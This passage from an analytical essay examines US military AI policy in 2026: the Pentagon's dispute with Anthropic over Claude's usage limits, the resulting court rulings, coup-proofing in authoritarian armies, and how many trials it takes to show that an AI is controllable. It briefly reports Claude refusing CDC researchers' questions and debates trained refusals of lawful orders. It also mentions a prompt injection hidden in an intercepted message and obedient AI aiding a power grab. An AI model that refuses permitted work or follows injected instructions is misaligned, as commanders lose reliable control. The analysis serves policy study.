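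Speed did not bring a quick victory either. Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with military success. The fast opening achieved some of its aims, including the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. But commanders who measure progress by the number of targets hit will keep seeking speed even when the extra strikes achieve little. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than settling whether a person or a machine made the decision, because armed forces that do not check cannot tell whether their tools are making things better or worse.

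## Whose control does the United States want over military AI?

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to adopt AI as fast as they could. In June President Trump ordered them to make sure their AI was controllable. Between the two orders, both men tried to drive Anthropic out of defence work. The armed forces were already using the company's model, Claude, and Anthropic insisted on two limits on how they could use it. The dispute shows more clearly than either order whose control Hegseth and Trump had in mind.

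### The January strategy

In his AI strategy for the Department of War, signed on 9 January 2026, Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

He did not define "alignment", and he may have used the word as AI researchers do. But elsewhere in the strategy he uses "aligned" for policies that fit together, and the sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. The sentence alone is thin evidence that he knowingly accepts AI with the wrong aims. His specific orders reveal more:

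- The Pentagon's AI office must measure how fast seven leading projects deploy their systems, and report the results every month.
- The office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that do not come from a statute.
- Within 180 days, which meant by 8 July, every contract for AI services had to allow "any lawful use".

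One of the seven projects develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the pressure for speed extends to decisions about whom to attack.

The strategy includes measures of speed, usage, "mission impact" and the models' objectivity, but no measure of how often a system fails or how quickly an operator can stop it. Hegseth lists testing among the areas where he wants to remove "blockers", but it is unclear whether he wants to remove obstacles to testing or regards the tests themselves as obstacles. On a literal reading, the new board might even waive parts of Directive 3000.09.

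### What NSPM-11 demands

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, and it outranks Hegseth's strategy but does not cancel it. It requires agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

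The memorandum calls a system reliable if it performs as required under given conditions, and robust if it maintains its performance in varied conditions, including some it was not designed for. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed".

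Armed drones are controllable if an officer can see that they have started attacking the wrong vehicles and can call them back. They are steerable if engineers can change what they try to attack. Neither definition includes a time limit for acting. An army might monitor a planning program and correct its errors, but only discover them a month later, after it had already bombed people because of them.

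To put these demands into practice, Trump ordered standard testing methods, a strategy for managing AI risk, a plan that includes an AI test range, and research on all four properties. The testing methods and the risk strategy were due within 120 days, by 3 October. He also claimed that competitors were deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Arguments for racing usually start from that premise, but he did not conclude that the United States should give up oversight too.

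An agency can adopt AI quickly and still control it, but the two orders conflict when a proper test takes longer than 30 days. For example, testers might need to watch several exercises over several months to find out whether officers notice a planning program's mistakes. Officials would then have to deploy the model before the test was finished or miss Hegseth's deadline. His office receives a monthly report on speed, but NSPM-11 creates no equivalent report on controllability, so officials have more reason to worry about a missed deadline than about an unfinished test.

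### The memorandum that Trump replaced

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (White House, October 2024). In that memorandum, Biden also warned that the United States might lose ground to rivals if it did not act with "responsible speed". He too wanted commanders in charge, and wrote that military AI should operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

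Biden went further than Trump in limiting what the government could do with AI it controlled. He ordered officials to write a framework that would prohibit the most dangerous uses and set minimum precautions for "high-impact" ones, including checking the data, testing the system, training its users and monitoring it afterwards. Agencies had to keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses and protect whistleblowers, but they could grant waivers for high-impact uses. Biden also told the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, though companies could decline. The tests would examine, among other things, whether a model could carry out malicious actions by itself.

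| Subject | October 2024 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | "Responsible speed" | Latest models within 30 days | Advanced models "without delay" |
| Testing | Minimum precautions for high-impact uses | Fewer "blockers" | Standard methods within 120 days |
| Prohibited uses | A list in a separate framework | No new list | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
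| Suppliers' power over use | No specific rule | No limits on lawful military uses | No supplier may be able to block or disable a system |

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". That is accurate about the order of priorities, though Biden's memorandum was also partly about speed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington campaign group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Trump did rescind the guidance associated with Biden's memorandum, presumably including the list of prohibited uses. He ordered a new governance policy within 90 days but did not require it to contain such a list.

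Biden defined "AI safety" as reducing harm to people and society from misuse, accidents and unintended behaviour, whereas Trump defined controllability but not safety. A fully controllable system can still harm other people, because the person in control may order it to.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's version of Claude had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and staff could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the contract terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

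These limits were purely contractual, so after delivering the model, Anthropic relied mainly on the Pentagon's promise to follow them. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A monitor in the software recorded a risk score for each request, but it could not block any requests, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to AI. It also demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research.

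Amodei defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for work in which a mistake might be so grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

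The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a company from defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies essential to national security, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is essential.

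Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company, even on civilian work. The American campaign against Iran, in which staff used Claude alongside Maven, began the following day. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

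The Pentagon denied that it wanted to do either thing Anthropic had prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, says in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department does not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the limits would have changed nothing at first, but the Pentagon was defending its right to change its mind without asking a supplier. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, and the targeting doctrine of April 2026 predicted that the armed forces might have to adopt completely autonomous systems.

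### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and a difference in their wording proved decisive. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic under the first law on 27 August. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Government lawyers had dropped their main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot fully explain. Their only remaining argument was that the government did not trust Anthropic.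 The court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and noted that officials were still discussing work with the company on a newer model, Mythos. The court also accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company.

On 25 September the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract. The company's intentions did not matter, because the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law also required malicious intent.

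The majority relied partly on two pieces of evidence, described in the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The refusal apparently happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The California court had found that the CDC was using the commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The evidence about the military operation is harder to reconcile with Amodei's public statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

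Both rulings are still in force. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts, but the California court's injunction blocks the broader ban on contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

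The courts also disagreed about motive. The California court saw retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. majority thought that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Each explanation probably fits a different part of what happened. The Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses" months before the public quarrel, and Hegseth's strategy applied the same demand to every supplier, so the Pentagon did want control over use. But it could have achieved that by ending the contract. Retaliation better explains the attempt to stop contractors from buying Claude for civilian work, which added nothing to that control.

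### What the other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. That summary does not give the terms. Hegseth had already ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language, so the companies had a strong reason to accept it. But the announcement doesn't show that each of them gave up every limit.

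Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed in support. The former officials and officers matter because the control argument usually assumes that military professionals want what the Pentagon was demanding. However, retired officers don't buy weapons, and they could have opposed the punishment of Anthropic without wanting suppliers to set limits.

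Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Rivals could see what keeping two limits cost Anthropic, so the episode may influence companies that the Pentagon never threatened. Those companies may sell armed forces a separate version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic had already done, and leave the public version unchanged.

### No off switch for the supplier

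NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all the national security agencies. They must ensure that no adversary or company, including the one that built the model, can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable, degrade or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The word "capability" makes the rule strict. If Claude or a similar model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off, whatever the contract says. The government could remove that capability only by running its own copy on machines the developer can't reach. But the White House also lets agencies comply through "contractual clauses", which can forbid a shutdown but can't make it impossible. Compliance could therefore range from running an isolated copy to relying on the developer's promise not to shut the model down.

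The rule also affects repairs. If a developer discovers that an enemy can make its model ignore orders by hiding instructions in an intercepted message, the developer may need permission before changing the copy that the armed forces are using. This requirement is reasonable because an unannounced update could introduce a fault during an operation. But slow approval would leave the weakness in place, and Hegseth also wants new models within 30 days, so agencies will have to review changes both quickly and carefully.

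NSPM-11 also requires agencies, to the extent the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies can terminate for default, which means the supplier is at fault, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The order covers subcontractors too. In principle, an agency could use it against a company whose models were repeatedly unreliable, since reliability is one of the policies. But the order came three months after the ban on Anthropic, which suggests that Trump was thinking mainly of suppliers that resist its policies.

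Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. The head of the agency must report each exception to two of the president's assistants. An exception would let the government keep an unusually capable model even if its supplier broke the rules, so the demand for control is not absolute.

### Should a supplier have a veto?

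The best argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut his budget, but neither can remove Amodei. A company that decides which military uses are acceptable holds a public power without being accountable to the public, even if it uses that power well. Its next chief executive might use it for worse reasons.

Someone also has to decide what a limit covers. Suppose the Navy uses a language model to sort radar reports, and another program uses the sorted reports to fire at incoming drones. People could disagree about whether the language model is taking part in "lethal autonomous warfare". If the company decides, a captain can't be sure that her defences will be available when she needs them. The Pentagon told the court that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing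 that the government, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

But the "veto" was weaker than Hegseth suggested. It covered two uses of Claude, under terms the Pentagon had been working with. Anthropic could not switch Claude off or see how the Pentagon was using it, and it offered to help a competitor take over. A defence ministry with several suppliers can refuse terms like these without declaring one of the suppliers a danger to national security.

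Anthropic's best argument is that a legal use can still be a bad use for a particular machine, and that the people who trained the machine may know this before its buyers do. In the earlier comparison of two hypothetical weapons, an army that underestimated how often one of them misfired could easily buy the wrong one. A supplier that had seen the test results could correct this mistake.

The supplier could also correct the mistake without a veto, by giving the government its test results and letting it decide. For weapons, this would be the best arrangement if the Pentagon had strong testers of its own to check those results. But the Pentagon has proposed cutting two-thirds of the funding for its operational test office, which would make checking harder and a supplier's warning more valuable. Disclosure would help less with surveillance, because Anthropic objected partly on the grounds that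 the law had not kept up with AI. Congress would have to update the law, and until it did, "all lawful uses" would include practices that legislators had never considered.

Reliability does not fully explain Anthropic's position either, because the company also said that dropping the limits would violate its founding values. If Claude became reliable enough to choose targets, the argument from knowledge would no longer apply, but Anthropic might still object.

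### What the government is selecting

The 2026 policies treat different ways of restraining an AI system very differently, depending on who holds them:

| Restraint | Who holds it | US position |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and correcting a system in use | Commanders | NSPM-11 requires it |
| Contractual limits on lawful uses | Developer | Hegseth ordered contracts without them |
| Switching off or secretly changing a system | Developer | NSPM-11 tells agencies to prevent it |
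| Refusals trained into a model | Developer, through the model | The D.C. Circuit accepted them as grounds for exclusion |

The US government is selecting for military AI that obeys the chain of command. It wants commanders, but not the developer, to be able to stop a system, and it does not want the system to refuse a lawful order.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon seems to have cared more about obedience than predictability. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every frontier model is unpredictable, as the government's concession in California implied. If unpredictability had been the main objection, the Pentagon would have had as much reason to reject the models of the eight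 companies it signed with in May. As far as the public record shows, those companies differed from Anthropic in the terms they were willing to accept.

This episode gives the control argument limited support. Hegseth was prepared to give up a model he considered "exquisite" to avoid a supplier's limits, which is stronger evidence than a speech in favour of control would be. But he had other suppliers, so he may have expected to lose little. He also allowed months for the removal and kept Claude available during a war. Nothing in the episode shows that he would have delayed deployment to get a system that commanders could stop more easily.

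The government will also have trouble getting models that obey it but are free of the developer's influence. Developers use the same kinds of training to make a model follow instructions and to make it refuse harmful ones. An agency that wants a "steerable" model needs someone who can shape the model's behaviour, and for now that is usually the company that trained it. NSPM-11 allows agencies to customise commercial models or build their own, which would give the government more control over how models behave but also more responsibility when training goes wrong.

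A model that never refuses also leaves every judgement about an order to people. American soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but "any lawful use" gives a model no similar role. Commanders and lawyers would have to stop a bad order before it reached the model, and a leader who could replace them might use an obedient model to seize power. Even without such a leader, the officers at Minab who relied on software to detect outdated intelligence would have needed a system that flagged a problem with the target they gave it.

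## Do China and other authoritarian states put control first?

Authoritarian rulers have often made their armies worse at fighting to make them easier to control, because a dictator has to worry about his own generals as well as foreign enemies. This history gives some reason to expect authoritarian states to care about human oversight of military AI, so Trump's claim that America's competitors neglect it may be wrong.

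### How rulers protect themselves from their armies

In a coup, a small group inside the state seizes power, usually with the army's help or consent. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) counts 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. Syria was one of the most coup-prone countries until Hafez al-Asad took power in 1970. He was still in power when Quinlivan wrote, and so was Saddam Hussein, who had ruled Iraq since 1979 and had lost a war in 1991.

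Quinlivan uses the term "coup-proofing" for what such rulers do to stay in power. They fill the posts a plotter would need with relatives or members of a trusted ethnic or religious group. They build a second army alongside the regular one and set up several security agencies to watch the soldiers and one another. These measures are expensive, so the rulers also have to find the money to pay for them.

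Quinlivan adds that these rulers encourage expertise in the regular army, partly because officers who understand the risks of a coup are less likely to attempt one. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge disagrees. In her view, an officer who wins battles easily could also organise a conspiracy, and other soldiers might follow him. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, describes four practices of rulers who fear a coup:

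- They promote officers for loyalty and get rid of some who have proved themselves in battle.
- They restrict training, especially live-fire exercises and large manoeuvres near the capital.
- They make even minor battlefield decisions at headquarters and move commanders often, so that no officer forms a close bond with his troops.
- They discourage officers from sharing information with one another, and punish those who bring bad news.

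Each practice makes an army less effective and only partly protects the ruler from coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that elaborate precautions keep rulers in office longer but leave the general risk of a coup high. Talmadge cites a similar result from Erica De Bruin, who found that rival armed forces do not reduce the number of coup attempts but make them less likely to succeed.

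### What it did to Iraq's army

The Iran-Iraq War (1980–1988) is one of two cases that *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge, 2011) examines in detail. In February 1986 Iraq had at least 700,000 ground troops and far better equipment than Iran. But to defend the Faw peninsula, its only outlet to the Gulf, it had posted 1,000 reservists in the city of Faw and a division of the Popular Army, a militia whose members the regime had chosen for loyalty.

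Iranian troops landed on 10 February during a rainstorm, and most of the militia soon abandoned their positions and equipment. Commanders seem to have hidden their early losses for fear of punishment, which may partly explain why Baghdad kept expecting the main attack elsewhere. Iraq then counterattacked for three weeks with chemical weapons and up to 200 air sorties a day, but regained very little. It suffered 8,000 to 10,000 casualties. Iran suffered about three times as many but held around 200 square kilometres.

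In May, Saddam sent four divisions to take Mehran, a lightly defended area across the border, and offered to exchange it for Faw. The general in charge wanted to seize the surrounding heights, but Saddam refused, apparently because this would have taken elite troops that he was keeping to defend Baghdad. The Iranians took the heights and attacked from there. The general asked for air support, but army officers could not deal directly with the air force, so his request had to go through Baghdad. By the time Baghdad approved it, his troops had retreated. Saddam recalled him and is believed to have had him executed.

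After these defeats Saddam changed his methods, mainly for the Republican Guard, the elite force he trusted most. He more than tripled its size, stopped moving its officers around and let them devise their own strategy. He gave field commanders more authority, withdrew many of the political officers who had reported on them, and let the services talk to each other. In 1988 the Guard won a quick series of battles that ended the war.

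Better equipment alone cannot explain the Iraqi army's improvement by 1988, because Iraq had about three times as much armour and artillery as Iran in 1982 and still could not break the stalemate. Part of the explanation is that Iran was a weaker opponent in 1988 than it might have been. Its leaders had credited their revolutionary militias with victories that owed a lot to regular officers, and in August 1986 they dismissed the general who had planned the attack on Faw.

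### When does the foreign enemy matter more?

Saddam had known for years that his methods were hurting his army, but he changed them only after six years of war. Talmadge's explanation is that a coup can remove a ruler overnight, while most wars leave him time to adapt. She concludes that even a very pressing external threat overrides the fear of a coup "only slowly and partially, if at all".

Iran's leaders never relaxed their hold on the military, even over the Revolutionary Guards, which they had created as a politically reliable force. One of their slogans was "Revolution Before Victory". In Talmadge's other case, South Vietnam's leaders gave the 1st Division the freedom and training that they denied to the rest of the army. In major battles, that division fought about as well as North Vietnamese units, while the rest of the army generally fought badly.

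A ruler can also take back the freedom he gives his commanders. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) attributes Iraq's improvement during its war with Iran to a change in Saddam's view of the threats he faced, and its poor performance in 1991 and 2003 to a further change after that war. It is hard to tell which threat moved him in 1986. Iraqi generals were blaming him for the defeats and demanding more independence, so he may have given it to them partly because refusing had become dangerous too.

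This history is the strongest evidence so far that governments will give up military performance for control, even during a war. The nuclear locks of the 1960s delayed American officers by minutes, whereas Iraq lost territory and thousands of soldiers because of Saddam's precautions. The racing argument is weak here if it treats the state as the one making the choice, because a ruler may prefer governing a weaker country to losing power in a stronger one.

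But Saddam wanted political control, which is different from controllability. In 1986 he could order almost any officer shot, yet he could not find out in time what was happening at Faw. A dictator who puts political control first when buying AI may get a system that nobody can turn against him but that nobody can use properly.

### Does China fit the pattern?

Talmadge does not expect every authoritarian government to behave like Saddam's. The danger of a coup is greatest under military juntas and personal dictators. A personal dictator has weakened every institution, so a rival needs only to arrest or kill him to take power. In a single-party state, the party can survive the loss of its leader, which should make the state about as safe from coups as a stable democracy. Talmadge's examples of communist armies that could fight well include China's in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962.

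A government with little to fear from its army can safely allow realistic training and independent commanders. It also needs a reason to do so, such as a powerful enemy or a wish to take territory, and China has both in its rivalry with the United States and its claim to Taiwan. On this reasoning, China would want roughly what the Pentagon wants from military AI. It would want to be able to recall a drone that is attacking Chinese ships, but would have no special reason to accept a slow or clumsy system merely to keep its generals weak.

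There are two reasons for doubt. China fought poorly against Vietnam in 1979, as Talmadge herself points out, although the same party was in power when it fought better in 1950 and 1962. Single-party rule therefore allows an effective army but does not guarantee one. Xi Jinping has also purged senior generals, officially for corruption. If he distrusts the officers who remain, China may be closer to the Iraqi pattern than one would expect from its institutions, and its commanders may be reluctant to tell him when a new system fails.

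Chinese writing on AI includes a version of the racing argument. CNAS's 2021 paper on international stability describes how Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. Armed forces would then have to leave decisions to machines or lose to an enemy that did. Some American writers call much the same idea "hyperwar". These are hypotheses about the future of war, and scholars who predict that people will lose control don't necessarily welcome it. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 contains a similar forecast about completely autonomous systems.

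Planners in both countries can imagine being forced to automate, so each side may be watching the other for signs that it has begun. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND volume, presents conflicting views on how this rivalry affects safety in a race for AI that can match people at most tasks. Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right.

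Talmadge's work suggests that beliefs also matter because rulers organise their armies against whatever they think is the most immediate threat to their own power. If China's leaders came to believe that American AI was about to make their nuclear deterrent useless, they might accept risks with their own AI systems that they would refuse today. But that belief might change very little if they were more worried about disloyal officers.

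Official promises don't settle which of these views is closer to the truth. In 2024 China joined the United States in stating that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a leader gives up little by making that promise, and the same is true of the Senate committee's proposed ban. Military exercises would be better evidence. They could show whether Chinese commanders may let a drone continue its attack after jamming cuts its link to the operator, and what happens to an officer who reports that the drone hit the wrong ship.

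### A tax on China's own chatbots

China's government accepts a disadvantage in civilian AI for the sake of control. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must keep them from producing political content that the Communist Party forbids. They have to filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain questions and test whether it does. This is a safety tax in the sense used here, although what it protects is the party's hold on public opinion. A government that cared only about catching up with American companies would not impose these requirements.

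It is harder to say how much capability the tax takes away. Training a model to refuse political questions might lower its accuracy, as safety training did in the *Safety Tax* experiments, but those experiments did not test political refusals. A fair test would compare one model's scores in mathematics, programming and military planning before and after the political training. Comparing a Chinese chatbot with an American one would not isolate the training's effect, since they also differ in data, computing power and much else.

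Censorship may hold AI companies back more by delaying releases than by making models less accurate. A company that must satisfy censors before a release loses time even if its model is just as capable. Under Hegseth's rule that the Pentagon must have new models within 30 days of release, a month of political testing would look like a serious handicap. But the delay matters less if every domestic competitor faces the same requirement, and a large home market can make up for a slower start.

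The content rules are weak evidence about weapons. They govern what the public can read, and an army can use a version of the model the public never sees, just as the Pentagon's Claude had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Political obedience is also a narrow kind of control, since a model that never mentions a forbidden subject may still misidentify a ship. The rules at least show that a government in a technological race will restrict its own companies when it thinks its hold on power is at stake. Talmadge finds the same priority in coup-proofed armies.

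### Russia has had to fight

The Soviet Union under Stalin faced both kinds of pressure. Talmadge lists it between 1937 and 1941, the years of Stalin's purge of the officer corps, among the regimes that organised their armies to prevent coups. As Nazi Germany became a greater danger to his rule than a coup, Stalin moved towards practices that helped the army fight. Soviet performance then improved, helped by Allied aid.

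President Putin had a sharper reminder of the problem in June 2023, when Wagner, a private army he had allowed to fight in Ukraine alongside the regular forces, mutinied and marched towards Moscow. A parallel force can protect a ruler from his army, but it may also turn against him, so he needs a way to guard against that too.

Fear of a coup has not stopped Russia from automating drones such as the V2U. A small attack drone is a poor tool for a coup, so Putin can let his engineers automate it without weakening his position. Russia was also quicker than Ukraine to adopt fibre-optic drones, which keep a pilot in control. Both choices are consistent with an army trying to hit more targets despite jamming. Fear of a coup would matter more for a system that directs whole brigades.

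### Would a dictator rather have machines than officers?

The history of coup-proofing supports two opposite conclusions. Authoritarian rulers have accepted weaker armies in exchange for control over them, so they may also insist on AI they can control, even if it performs worse. Or they may be unusually keen on AI because it could do the work of people they distrust. A drone has no family ties to army officers and cannot be persuaded to join a conspiracy. Perimeter, the Soviet backup system for ordering nuclear retaliation, was an early step towards this kind of automation.

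AI might relieve a ruler of some of the military cost of each precaution:

| Precaution against a coup | Military cost | What AI might offer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting for loyalty | Poor commanders | Planning advice for loyal but mediocre officers | They cannot tell when the advice is bad |
| Restricting training | Unskilled troops | Weapons that need less skill to use | Nobody has practised for their failure |
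| Deciding everything at headquarters | Slow reactions | Faster analysis in the capital | An enemy can jam the links to the front |
| Restricting information | Leaders misjudge the battle | Sensors that report directly to the top | Officers can still falsify what sensors miss |

A shortage of trusted men is another reason for a ruler to be interested. Quinlivan estimates how large a security force a trusted group could supply if every man aged 20 to 39 in it served. Syria's Alawites, Asad's religious minority, made up 12% of the population, and about 11.4% of Syrians were men of that age, so the Alawites could supply about 13.7 men per 1,000 inhabitants. Keeping order by force during an internal conflict may take 20 per 1,000, as it did in Northern Ireland.

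Suppose that automation lets one trusted man do the work of k men. The group can then supply the whole force if k is at least 20 divided by the number of men it has per 1,000 inhabitants. Quinlivan's figures give these results:

| Trusted group | Share of population | Men aged 20–39 per 1,000 inhabitants | k if all of them serve | k if a quarter serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's Sunni Arabs | 20% | 27.8 | No automation needed | 2.9 |
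| Syria's Alawites | 12% | 13.7 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Saddam's own tribe | 0.1% | 0.14 | 144 | 576 |

The row for a medium-sized minority is the most worrying. A regime drawn from a minority of that size normally has to recruit from communities it distrusts, especially for a large field army, and has to consider whether those soldiers would obey an order to fire on their own people. If surveillance software and armed drones made each loyal man six times as productive, the regime could do without those recruits. A single family or tribe would still need outsiders unless machines did nearly all the work.

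But a ruler who replaced his officers with machines would depend on the engineers who run them, and those engineers could threaten him even if generals without troops no longer could. Quinlivan quotes Edward Luttwak's definition of a coup as beginning with the "infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus". In a conventional army, plotters need several units to join them or at least stay in barracks. If one command system directed thousands of drones, the critical segment might be a dozen engineers who could change its software or copy its keys.

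A careful dictator would probably treat his AI engineers as Saddam treated his generals. He would hire them for loyalty, have one agency watch another, and buy separate AI systems for the army and the palace guard so that neither could defeat the other. This would protect him, but engineers hired for loyalty may miss faults that better ones would find, and two forces whose systems do not share data may fire on each other. He might also refuse to let AI run anything important, in which case his fear of a coup would slow automation.

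The answer therefore probably depends on the type of system as well as the type of regime. Missiles and small drones pose little threat to a ruler, so even one who fears losing power can buy the most effective models available. AI that monitors officers and the public directly strengthens his hold on power. He has reason to adopt it early and tolerate its mistakes, since the people it wrongly accuses cannot vote him out. He has more to fear from systems that command large forces, so he has reason to demand control over them even if their performance suffers.

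Emery-Xu and colleagues assume in their model that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters. That may be true of casualties, but autocracies may care more about keeping control of their AI. A dictator may worry less than an elected leader about a targeting program killing foreign villagers, but far more about someone else learning to give it orders.

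## Would a demand for control produce AI that is in fact safe?

Even a ruler who insists on AI that he can control has to be able to tell whether a supplier's system is controllable. Defence ministries can compare prices, speeds and trial results, but they cannot see how a system will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

A ministry might have to choose between attack drones from two suppliers, without knowing that one drone ignores a recall order once in 1,000 times and the other once in 100,000. It tests each drone with 300 recall orders. The worse drone has about a 74% chance of obeying all of them (0.999³⁰⁰), and the better drone has a 99.7% chance. Both therefore get a perfect score nearly three times in four, and the ministry will then probably buy whichever is cheaper or faster. Although the ministry sincerely wants control, this has little influence on which drone it gets.

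### How many tests are enough?

A larger trial would separate the two drones, and a short calculation shows how large it has to be. If a system fails with probability p each time, and one trial does not affect the next, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly rule out any failure rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the p for which

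(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000, because the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials.

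Engineers already work with limits of this kind. Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) grade protective systems by how often they may fail when somebody needs them. The failure limits below come from *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, and the rule of three supplies the last column:

| Level | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
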